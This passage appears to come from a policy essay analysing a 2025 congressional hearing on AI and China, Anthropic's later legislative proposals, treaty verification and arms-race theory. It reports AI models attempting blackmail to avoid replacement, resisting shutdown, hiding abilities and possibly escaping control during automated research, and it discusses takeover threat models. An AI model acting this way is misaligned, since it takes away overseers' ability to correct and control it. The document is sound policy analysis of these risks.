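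Amodei said this was because the evidence had changed. He pointed above all to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously advanced AI could threaten computer security. This is consistent with what he said about waiting for risks to become clearly defined. Waiting also meant that Anthropic asked for binding rules about six months before the earliest date Clark had given for powerful AI, which left Congress little time to pass any.

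In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to Amodei's part in setting the pace. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could benefit the company in front, though it would also reduce its revenue.

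In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in private, which gave the critics something more concrete. The draft allowed the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the dangers that counted included a model escaping its developer's control, so the draft covered the kind of accident Clark had described. It also required outside evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

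Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that under the bill evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, but the bill did not require it to consider the harm of releasing the model. The draft bill would also override state laws on frontier AI. Hashim thought the bill arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

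He did find improvements on a rival bill, including better provisions on company security and automated research. He also saw a motive other than profit, which was that Anthropic wanted protection from arbitrary orders after the executive branch had targeted it. That is a fair concern, but it is a better reason to limit political interference than to let evaluators certify themselves. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

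Amodei (2026) published a new outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026. He called for risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. He also proposed "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a piece for the conservative *National Review*, reported that his proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

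Clark told Khanna that it was too early to require even a check of a company's own standards. Seventeen months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wanted the law to place outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast those companies could develop AI. He still rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also said he believed AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

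## The case that superintelligence endangers everyone

Clark's argument depended on American companies being careful, but Mark Beall warned the committee about AI that even a careful company might be unable to control. In his written statement, he said that if any nation developed superintelligence "in today's environment", the result could be an existential crisis. He thought this was especially true of a hostile nation, but he did not exempt the United States.

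### Two races

Beall told the members that the United States was "not in one race with China, but two". The first is the familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, in which AI provides new tools. The second is the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". A lead is much less useful in the second race, because the danger is that someone builds superintelligence before anybody knows how to control it. Mowshowitz liked this distinction. He called the race to superintelligence "the race that counts" and wrote that by default everyone loses it, even if America finishes first.

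In his opening statement, Beall cited Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners who had warned about losing control of AI, and said that people building these systems were buying remote bunkers, but he did not explain how people would lose control. Developers' fear is relevant, but a bunker is poor evidence of what an AI system will do. Beall gave a better reason when Moran questioned him more than an hour later. He said that AI systems "are not really built" and that "They are grown." Developers train a system and then watch how it behaves, because they cannot work out its behaviour by examining its internal details. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a talk published a few weeks before the hearing, Beall had asked his audience to imagine such a system pursuing goals that nobody had programmed and resisting attempts to shut it down.

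If developers cannot tell what goals a system has, they may train one that pursues something they never intended. If that system is also far more capable than they are, they may be unable to correct it. The blackmail test supports the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. The claim that people could not correct a superintelligent system is much harder to support, because nobody can test it before such a system exists.

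Beall's examples of harm fit his argument less well. He said such systems could destroy electric grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world. But a hostile government or a criminal could order a system to do any of these things, and then it would matter a great deal who owned the system. A member who worried only about China could therefore accept all these examples and miss Beall's main point.

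### Protect, promote, prepare

Beall summed up his policy as "protect, promote, and prepare". The first two meant protecting and promoting American technology to compete with China. He told Hinson that Congress should urgently consider the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese users from renting restricted chips through cloud services. He said Congress also had to decide when a model is too capable to publish, since Chinese developers can download an open model and run it on chips they already have. He wanted deregulation, exports of American AI to allies, and much faster adoption by the armed forces, which he thought could become "twice as lethal at half the cost". But he told LaHood that smart federal guardrails now might prevent a later overreaction like the one he thought had followed an accident in nuclear power.

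Beall said that to prepare for superintelligence, Congress urgently needed data on the abilities and risks that would appear as systems became more powerful. He asked it to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of losing control of a system and of someone turning one into a weapon, so that members could make "informed choices on behalf of the public".

He did not name any tests. Such a programme might examine whether models resist shutdown, hide their abilities or can do AI research unaided, which would go well beyond the weapons and cyberattack testing that Clark described. Secrecy makes sense for weapons tests, because a good test of whether a model can help design a virus may also help someone design one. It makes less sense for tests of loss of control, because outside researchers could not check classified results and American officials would find it hard to use them to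 persuade Beijing that the danger was real.

The programme would also do no more than measure the danger. In May, Beall had asked for funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and for shutdown mechanisms that a superhuman system could not override. He made neither request to the committee, so members heard that people might lose control of superintelligence but heard no proposal for research that might prevent it.

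### What Beall wrote and what he said

The last part of preparation was a narrow dialogue with China. Beall's written statement and spoken testimony differed most on this point, though he changed the wording elsewhere too.

| Subject | Written statement | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|
| What America has partly woken up to | "the existential challenge in front of us" | "the strategic challenge in front of us" |
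| What humanity is racing against | "time and our own creation" | "time" |
| What leading scientists warn of | "existential risk with ASI" | systems "that human beings may lose control of" |
| What could follow if a nation builds ASI | "an existential crisis" | "a crisis" |
| When ASI is dangerous | "in the wrong hands or without guardrails" | "in the wrong hands and without guardrails" |
| How the superintelligence race can end | "cannot be won – only survived" | Nothing equivalent |
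| What America may need | "a treaty" | "ways to channel competition away from mutual destruction" |
| When to talk to Beijing | No condition | If powerful, uncontrollable systems appear imminent |
| What verification might make possible | "a deal" | "a discussion" about guardrails |
| Federal testing | No proposal | A classified programme |

Almost all of Beall's changes about China in the spoken version made the proposal easier for this committee to accept. He dropped the treaty and a comparison with the superpowers stepping back from nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. He added reassurances that he was not suggesting "Facebook friend requests" and that America's concerns about forced labour would remain. He also promised a plan for "American dominance in the 21st century". The spoken version is much longer than the written one, so he wasn't cutting for time.

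Beall's proposal had been even stronger in May. He told an audience that included many technologists that America probably needed a "grand bargain with the Chinese" and an AGI treaty, and that the government should prepare options as drastic as nationalization. In that talk, he warned that the AGI race could only be survived. By June he was applying the warning to superintelligence, a more distant technology.

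These three versions suggest that Beall fitted his proposal to his audience, as a lobbyist might, but they do not show that he had become less worried. His spoken warning was clearer in one respect, because it mentioned people losing control and the written statement did not. He also corrected an exaggeration in the written statement, where he had written that Nobel laureates "in physics and computer science" spoke "in unison" of existential risk. There is no Nobel Prize in computer science, and scientists disagree about the risk. The change from "or" to "and" was probably a slip, because it would mean that superintelligence was dangerous only in the wrong hands, which contradicts the rest of his argument. The texts do not show whether he softened the language because he was advised to, because he chose to, or because he was improvising.

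At least one member, Tokuda, seems to have read the stronger, written version of Beall's testimony. Tokuda told him that his testimony made clear that ASI was "one of the largest existential threats", and Beall had used the word "existential" only in writing.

### The members who came closest

After showing his film clip, Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". His AGI Safety Act would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. He also warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil ...". He did not distinguish the danger of AI controlled by Beijing from the danger of AI that nobody controls.

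Mowshowitz agreed with the bill's aim but wrote that no one has any idea how to ensure that AGI meets either requirement. If strictly enforced, the bill would then amount to a ban on AGI until someone found a way. Krishnamoorthi's demand also leaves a gap, because a company can use a system internally for months before releasing it, and a system doing AI research there could escape human control without ever reaching a customer.

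Moulton wanted "a Geneva convention-like agreement" to limit the most extreme things adversaries might do with AI. He was thinking mainly of war and of China, and said he was much less concerned about whether Americans would follow the rules. Beall told him that the United States had to know what it wanted on three subjects. The first was that AI might invent new missiles or missile defences and upset the strategic balance. The second was that countries were deploying weapons that could kill without a human decision, which the Pentagon had tried to regulate for its own forces in a 2012 directive. The third was superintelligence, but Moulton's time ran out before Beall could say what an agreement on it should contain.

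The Geneva comparison suits weapons better than superintelligence. The Geneva Conventions protect prisoners, civilians and the wounded, and investigators can collect evidence after a breach. If a country lost control of a superintelligent system, there might be no one able to investigate.

Tokuda came closest to Beall's view. She said people were still struggling to manage today's models, which were probably the simplest they would ever have to manage. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether that could have global consequences "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". If a Chinese accident could harm Americans, beating China would not be enough to protect them, and the United States would also have an interest in Chinese systems being safe.

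Beall and Mahnken, like Clark, do not seem to have answered Tokuda's question in writing. The transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has only a placeholder where the replies should appear. Beall's view is hardly in doubt, though, since he had said in May of an escaped superintelligence that "no army can defeat it, no firewall can contain it".

Lawmakers outside the committee had similar fears. At a later gathering with AI experts, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the race might be "engineering our own destruction", according to an article on the website of Rep. Min's office.

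### The red line

Moran said he understood that programmers no longer write each rule an AI system follows, and that AI would soon do its own research and write its own programming, sometimes in ways "we can't control". He asked the witnesses where the red line was that the Chinese must not cross.

Beall placed the threshold where an AGI-level system "could take control of its own destiny" and build its successors. Until then, people decide what the next model learns and how to test it. Afterwards, the system may choose the training data, write the tests and judge the results, so people must either trust its work or check it with tools it also built. Research may also speed up, leaving less time for checking.

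Clark gave a concrete example of the same worry when he spoke of a blackmailing system designing its own successor. He described a system that tries blackmail only "very occasionally", but even rare misbehavior can become likely over many tasks. If, for illustration, a system misbehaved in one task out of a thousand and each task were independent, its chance of completing 10,000 research tasks without misbehaving would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. Most of the failures might be harmless or easy to catch. But an automated laboratory could run far more tasks than its staff could read, and one bad failure in the design of a successor could outlast the system that caused it.

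Moran had asked about a line for the Chinese, and the one Beall proposed applied to everybody. Moran agreed, but then compared the moment to when America established itself as a superpower and added that "we have to win this race". He may have meant that automated research was dangerous in anyone's hands, or that China must not achieve it first. In the second case, he and Beall supported the same line for different reasons.

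Companies can automate research gradually, so they could cross the line Beall called "very clear" without any single step looking like a crossing. A system might write code, then choose experiments, then run whole projects while a person approves each stage. Beall did not say what measurement would show that a company had reached the line, or whether it should have to stop there. He said only that the government had to get involved in testing and train its own people to understand what was happening. The government will be late if it waits until "the danger starts" to get involved.

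### Racing and cooperating with the same chips

In May Beall said that treating the two races as one "invites catastrophe", and that America had to dominate the contest with China without causing a disaster in the race to superintelligence. But both races depend on the same chips, electricity and researchers. A data centre that serves the military can also train the next model, and a model that improves at writing military software also improves at writing AI software. The deregulation and acceleration that Beall recommended for the contest with China therefore also bring superintelligence closer.

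In his May talk, he warned that a country fearing permanent disadvantage might bomb data centres, sabotage training runs or start a war before its rival reached AGI. This warning is another problem for his position, because an open American drive for dominance would feed the fear. Chinese officials would also have little reason to believe that the drive would stop short of superintelligence.

Rivals have managed something like this before, though. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, while both went on building missiles. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two countries could not agree on inspections. Rivals can evidently cooperate on a technology while competing over it, if their agreement is narrow and each can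 monitor whether the other is keeping to it.

An AI agreement could be narrow in the same way. America and China might keep selling models and equipping their armies with them, and limit only the largest training runs or the use of AI to design its own successors. Both would still give up something in their competition, and the country in the lead would have the most to give up, because the best commercial and military models come from the work the agreement would restrict.

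Chip controls could help or hinder such a bargain. Clark wrote in September that they preserve America's "bargaining position in establishing international norms", and the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. But Beijing could see a proposal to limit training as an attempt to freeze an American lead. The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips, which foreigners would find harder to count.

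### What verification would require

In both his written and spoken testimony, Beall made an arrangement with China conditional on verification, but he did not tell the committee how verification would work. He had described the difficulty in May, contrasting nuclear weapons, which need enrichment facilities and leave radiological signatures, with AGI, which needs computing power, electricity and expertise that exist in dozens of facilities around the world.

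Of these, computing power is the easiest to monitor, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Torres noted at the hearing that ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines critical to advanced chips and that TSMC was the leading manufacturer of the chips. Clark thought China was several years from matching them. Governments could count chips as they leave the factory, and location checks like those Moolenaar proposed could help track them afterwards. The scale of chip smuggling into China shows that the US government was far from being able to track even its own country's exports.

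Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory, and that developers should keep records of each training run. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and check that the saved weights matched the training a developer had declared, without the developer having to publish its model or data. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. Several technical problems remain to be solved.

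A method that catches forbidden training runs might still miss automated research, which Beall feared most. Such research consists largely of running an existing model to write code, propose experiments and analyse the results. From outside, this can look like ordinary commercial use, and many of the experiments may be small. To verify Beall's red line, each country would have to know what the other was using its models for. That would probably require access to company records or on-site inspections, and both would expose competitively important secrets.

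Beall himself told Johnson that developers would train future systems "in a distributed fashion", so inspectors could not rely on finding one enormous data centre. Better training methods would let a cheat do more with fewer chips, so the two countries would have to keep lowering any limit based on computing power. Clark estimated that searching a single model for hidden behaviour takes a month's work, so testing how finished models behave would be slow. Neither government is likely to lend the other its best models for that long.

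Verification only has to reveal cheating early enough for the other country to respond. This is easier if the limit is well short of the danger and much harder once AI is speeding up its own development, which is a good reason to start early. Beall told the committee to consider talks if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, but by then there might be only months left to agree on inspections that could take years to arrange. His written advice was better because it set no such condition. Clark had a modest suggestion that would help in the meantime. In his September answers, he wrote that a well-funded Bureau of Industry and Security was essential both to enforce chip controls and "to verify future agreements", though he did not say what those agreements might be.

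### Talks without verification

The United States and China began talking without settling any of this. They agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to hold them even if competition is the only concern. By September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

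After that meeting, in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Although the name resembles Beall's proposal, Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as ChinaTechNews explained in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese government called it simply an AI dialogue. Both governments described its purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither description mentioned limits or inspections. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

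An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would also help in the situation Tokuda described, where one state loses control of a system and the rest of the world has to deal with it, but the system would already be out of control by the time anyone used the channel.

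## Did the China frame help or distort the discussion of risk?

Nearly everything the members said about losing control of AI came up while they were discussing how to beat China. Scholars of political communication would call this framing. In Robert Entman's widely used 1993 definition, framing an issue means selecting parts of it to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes and its remedy. A frame can lead people to choose a different remedy than they otherwise would have, even if everything they say within it is true.

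For example, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, testified to a House subcommittee that deals with intellectual property that leading companies planned to build superintelligence and that AI on that level would "upend the political system". The first implication it drew "within the scope of this hearing" was that the government should protect those companies' trade secrets.

The discussion also narrowed to China during Dunn's five minutes. He began with the blackmail test of an American model, but Clark moved on to Chinese models, "which is where severe risks could come from". Dunn then asked about hidden behaviour only in Chinese systems, and finished by asking Mahnken what to watch for "in the Chinese AI world". The test had shown a model resisting replacement, probably because of the way developers everywhere train AI. By the end, the discussion was about the risk from Chinese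 models, with Chinese secrecy treated as the cause and studying the models as the remedy. Studying them is sensible, but nobody had asked what an American company should have to do when its own model fails such a test.

Dusty Johnson went further. He restated Beall's warning about "any Nation" developing superintelligence as "if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis," and concluded, "Okay. I get it. We have got to win." Johnson then asked about the location of data centres, and Beall did not correct his version of the warning.

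### Counting the questions

Readers can use the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party to check how much of the hearing concerned AI acting against people's wishes.

| Member | Main subjects of questions | AI acting against people's wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | DeepSeek, chips, a test in which a model let a person die | Yes |
| Moolenaar (R) | Chip smuggling, export controls, immigration | No |
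| Carson (D) | Propaganda and deepfakes | No |
| LaHood (R) | The state-law moratorium | No |
| Dunn (R) | The blackmail test, sleeper agents, mistakes Congress might make | Yes |
| Moulton (D) | State laws, international limits on extreme uses | Borderline |
| Johnson (R) | Data centres, safety against speed | Borderline |
| Torres (D) | Superintelligence as a prize, energy, chips | No |
| Hinson (R) | Allies, conflicts of interest, espionage | No |
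| Brown (D) | Jobs and training | No |
| Nunn (R) | Chinese military AI, cyberattacks | No |
| Tokuda (D) | Agency budgets, infrastructure, loss of control by any state | Yes |
| Moran (R) | Energy, slowing China, automated research | Yes |
| Khanna (D) | Mandatory outside checks, jobs | Borderline |

The questions and answers run to about 1,270 numbered lines. Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Moran raised the subject in exchanges that take up about 135 of them, or 11 percent, and Moran's exchange accounts for well over a third of that. Krishnamoorthi's opening remarks about *The Matrix* and his AGI bill add two dozen lines.

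A stricter count would include only those who treated American AI as a possible source of the danger. Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda did so explicitly, and Dunn did at first. Moran is harder to classify, because he mentioned AI working in ways "we can't control" but then asked how America could "harness" automated research and deny it to China.

Khanna was the only member to ask the witnesses whether companies should have to accept outside checks, and he did not mention loss of control. Only Krishnamoorthi connected that danger with a legal duty on American developers, when he announced his AGI Safety Act, which was still unfinished. The four other AI bills that speakers promoted that morning were already written, but none was aimed at AI escaping control. Two were about chips, one would keep Chinese and Russian models out of federal agencies, and Nunn's would require a government strategy for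 AI.

### The people who were encouraged

Several people who follow AI risk closely thought the hearing had gone remarkably well. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, wrote that members had shown a level of awareness "that would have been unthinkable just months ago". He accepted that the focus was on beating China but found substantial attention to safety too. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted at length, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history" and stressed that it was supposed to be a routine hearing on competition with China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a national-security think tank, gave the hearing a segment in a podcast episode (Allen, *Senate Strikes AI Law Moratorium, Courts Rule on Copyright Cases*), whose full title ends with "Congress Talks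 AGI".

Dylan Matthews of *Vox* was more guarded. His Future Perfect article, *The One Big Beautiful Bill is one big disaster for AI* (2025), called both parties' concern "surprisingly strident and detailed", but pointed out that Republican senators were finishing a budget bill that same day and trying to add a clean-energy tax that would have made AI data centres harder to build. Hashim noticed a contradiction that mattered more for safety, which was that Congress still looked ready to stop states from regulating AI for a decade.

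These reactions suggest an argument for the China frame. A hearing on AI safety would probably have attracted members who already worried about it. This one put Beall's warning before a committee full of people interested in defence and trade, and a Republican like Moran could ask about automated research without sounding hostile to American business. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said it was an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. She meant this as a criticism, but it also gives people worried about superintelligence a reason to connect their concerns to China.

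The argument is plausible, but the hearing isn't enough to establish that the China frame drew members' attention to loss of control. Dunn, who had read Clark's newsletter, greeted him as someone he had met before. Krishnamoorthi mentioned "a previous meeting" in which Clark had described asking Claude about his diary. Briefings and newsletters may have done more than the hearing's title to get these members thinking about loss of control.

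Other lawmakers had evidently come to worry about uncontrolled AI for different reasons. A few weeks earlier Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had attacked the moratorium on state AI laws by saying she would not vote for "the development of Skynet and the rise of the machines", according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and Greene mentioned it in defense of states' rights. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has a bill about the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, says in its summary that the bill is not about AI as a tool in human hands, so a foreign rival has little place in it. These arguments may not have moved Moran or Dunn, however.

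The encouraged observers also quoted selectively. Hashim and Matthews both cited Johnson's remark that anybody who doesn't feel urgency "is not paying attention", and Hashim also quoted his suspicion that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many members. Neither quoted Johnson's next few sentences, which tied the urgency to winning. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk discuss strategy, Abby Babby (2025) told advocates in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* that policymakers already understood that AI was a big deal and now needed to hear what to do about it. Babby also summarized Moran's point as how dangerous it would be "to let China achieve this capability", which is a fair reading of Moran but a different danger from the one Beall had described.

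Coverage outside this circle emphasized other parts of the hearing. Nimitz Tech, a newsletter that summarizes congressional hearings on technology, put electricity and computing power first among its highlights. The Fox Business article quoted Krishnamoorthi's line that a "nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress". He had just shown the film clip of a rogue AI army, but the article left out the clip and gave only his preceding sentences about China dominating AGI, so readers would naturally think the nightmare was Chinese dominance. The article also didn't mention the blackmail test or Beall's warning about losing control.

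### How new was it?

Congress had already heard about the dangers of advanced AI in hearings that had little to do with China. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models. That July the subcommittee heard from Amodei and two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Russell (2023) wanted AI systems to have an off-switch, and wanted its use to be mandatory if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. In September 2024 the subcommittee heard from several former AI company insiders, including William Saunders and Helen Toner, both formerly of OpenAI. Both warned of what AGI might do. Time reported that Saunders spoke of "novel biological weapons" and that Toner said many leading figures in AI believed the worst case was "literal human extinction".

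This makes Wildeford's "in history" hard to accept. The 2023 hearings gave the subject more time and were also bipartisan, even though their titles didn't mention China. The subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, later published a joint framework for licensing advanced AI.

The June hearing looks much better when compared with the Senate Commerce Committee hearing seven weeks earlier, in May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz complained that Altman now opposed all meaningful regulation and acted "as if AI poses no major downside risks". It was a real change for four House members to ask about AI that disobeys people. They also had better material than the senators had in 2023. Dunn could ask about an experiment in which a model had attempted blackmail, and Moran about research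 that AI companies were already starting to automate.

Hashim compared the new mood with that of spring 2023 and thought it was "more grounded, more action-oriented, and more durable", though he added that this might be wishful thinking. The claim about action was the weakest of the three. In 2023 the head of an AI company had asked to be licensed, but in June 2025 the AI company that testified thought it was too early even for mandatory checks.

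### How talk of a race could make AI more dangerous

Mowshowitz thought most of the hearing was "orchestrated rhetoric that assumes the conclusion". Members assumed the important question was whether democracy or authoritarianism would win. They often equated winning with market share, and did not explain how a larger share would make anyone safer. He welcomed Moran's question about automated research as a sign of progress, but thought it still showed "way too much obsession with 'beat China'".

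In 2018, seven years before the hearing, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that talking about AI development as a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing. They argued that such talk can crowd out careful discussion, make cooperation look naive, and start an actual race, in which developers would be tempted to cut corners on safety.

A simple model published two years earlier by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman shows how the last step might work. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Only the winner's precautions determine how safe the world is. A team that thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster will give up a great deal of safety for a better chance of winning. Teams all take more care when they mind less about losing. So rhetoric that makes the rival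 seem more frightening can raise the danger even if it contains no information about how to build AI.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a mistake even on the premises of those who want a race. They accept two premises: that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. But a system that could defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The first premise also makes losing control more likely. If ASI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or attack, so the advantage would be decisive only if ASI's abilities grew extremely fast. Existing methods of control are most likely to fail during such rapid growth, when engineers have the least time to invent others. A race adds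 to the danger by giving each government a reason to move people and computers from work on control to work on capabilities.

In one example, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of an ASI they are about to build. They also see a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider equally bad. They go ahead because 10 is less than 20. If they had put the chance of a Chinese ASI at 5 percent, the same reasoning would have led them to stop, even though their own system would be no more dangerous. Exaggeration about China can therefore make a country accept a risk that it would otherwise refuse.

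Katzke and Futerman think that governments which understood all this would face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their illustration of the trust dilemma, each country gets 10 points if both show restraint and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will show restraint with probability *p* can expect 10*p* points from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

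That result depends heavily on the 10 points assigned to mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, a country would need to think restraint by the other side more likely than not. The scores are only illustrative, but the example shows that a government has to consider restraint by the other side likely enough before it stops. Lawmakers who hear testimony that China is making "an all-out push" lower their estimate of that probability, *p*.

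Transformer's article has some evidence of the effect in China. In the summer of 2025, Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it matches what the theory predicts.

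The article draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hashim and two colleagues about how technology companies have used the story of a race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models told voters it would "let China take the lead on AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Hashim, who had been so encouraged by the hearing, also worked on the paper. The two positions are compatible, because people can join the discussion of risk through the China frame and then be led by it to the wrong conclusion.

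By October 2026 the warning had reached mainstream international relations scholarship. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that their field has mostly studied how narrow AI might affect war. They list two familiar dangers of an arms race, that the other country wins and that the race leads to war, and add a new one, that everybody loses control of the AI. They write that a country with superintelligence might come to dominate all the others, but that if the system escapes, "it might itself become the hierarch".

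### What can be said in reply

Most of the hearing was about a broader technological contest with China, including chips, electricity and exports, rather than a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Katzke and Futerman themselves write that seeking a general technological lead over China "need not include a race to ASI". Their argument against such a race applies directly to Torres, who wanted one. It applies to Moolenaar and Mahnken only to the extent that the broader contest also brings superintelligence closer, as Beall's own recommendations probably would.

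A second reply starts from the trust dilemma, in which restraint appeals only to a government that believes it might lose control. Officials who are confident they can control ASI will see it as a prize and race for it even if they expect the other side to hold back. Someone therefore has to persuade them of the danger before they will consider cooperation. Beall was doing that in June, and promising American dominance may have been justified if that was the way to get them to listen. The focus on rivalry also led to Tokuda's question. Because the committee was thinking about Chinese AI, she could ask what would happen to everyone else if China lost control of it.

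Opponents of regulation were not the only people who helped create the China frame. According to Transformer, some of the people who shaped the Biden administration's chip controls were worried about AGI. They feared an authoritarian superintelligence and wanted to slow China down. Open Philanthropy, the charity Hinson had asked Clark about, funded CSET and RAND, two research institutes that influenced the policy. (The article discloses that the charity, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.) The Trump administration kept the goal of beating China but pursued it by removing rules at home and selling American technology abroad. Anyone who uses the China frame to promote safety should expect this kind of change, because the frame sets winning as the goal and whoever is in power decides how to pursue it.

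Judging by the June 2025 hearing, the China frame did more to draw attention to the risks than to advance remedies. Dunn and Moran asked good questions, and they might not have attended a hearing on loss of control. But the committee spent most of its time on bills and recommendations that would have applied mainly to China. Only in the last few minutes did it discuss the most obvious response to the blackmail test, which was to impose a duty on the companies whose models had resorted to blackmail.

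### What members say elsewhere

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, tried to find out whether this pattern holds across Congress. Its author spent a few hundred dollars to have an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for every current member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity "not just the US", and how much competition with China drove their views. The author compared the scores with ratings of each member's ideology.

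The search found nothing substantial from 151 members. Only about 20 appeared to take AGI seriously, and they did not split along party lines, although those most concerned about humanity's survival were mostly Democrats. Most members who talked about AI were thinking of China, and the most conservative were the most likely to think only of China.

The author's notes on 21 individuals, ten of them Republicans, bear more directly on the China frame. Six of the ten Republicans worry only or mainly about losing a race to China. Nancy Mace of South Carolina, for example, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Among the ten Democrats and one independent, only Elissa Slotkin of Michigan falls into that group. So for most of these Republicans, taking AGI seriously had not led to worrying about control. Hawley is the clearest exception, and his objection,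 that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", has nothing to do with China.

The survey lists Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran but not Dunn. Its author describes Moran as concerned about safety "but still very focused on US-China relations", and warns that Tokuda's entry rests on very few statements. Some of those statements may well come from the June hearing, in which case the survey partly counts the same evidence twice.

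The analysis has other weaknesses. The author calls the scores noisy and says that an AI wrote much of the code. The author checked many of the quotations and found at least one minor mistake, but only spot-checked the scores. A single speech could make a member who rarely talks about AI look obsessed with China. A commenter who had recently started working in politics raised the more basic problem that a politician can sincerely express concern about something and then vote against every bill that addresses it, since any bill has flaws to use as an excuse.

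### A test of the frame

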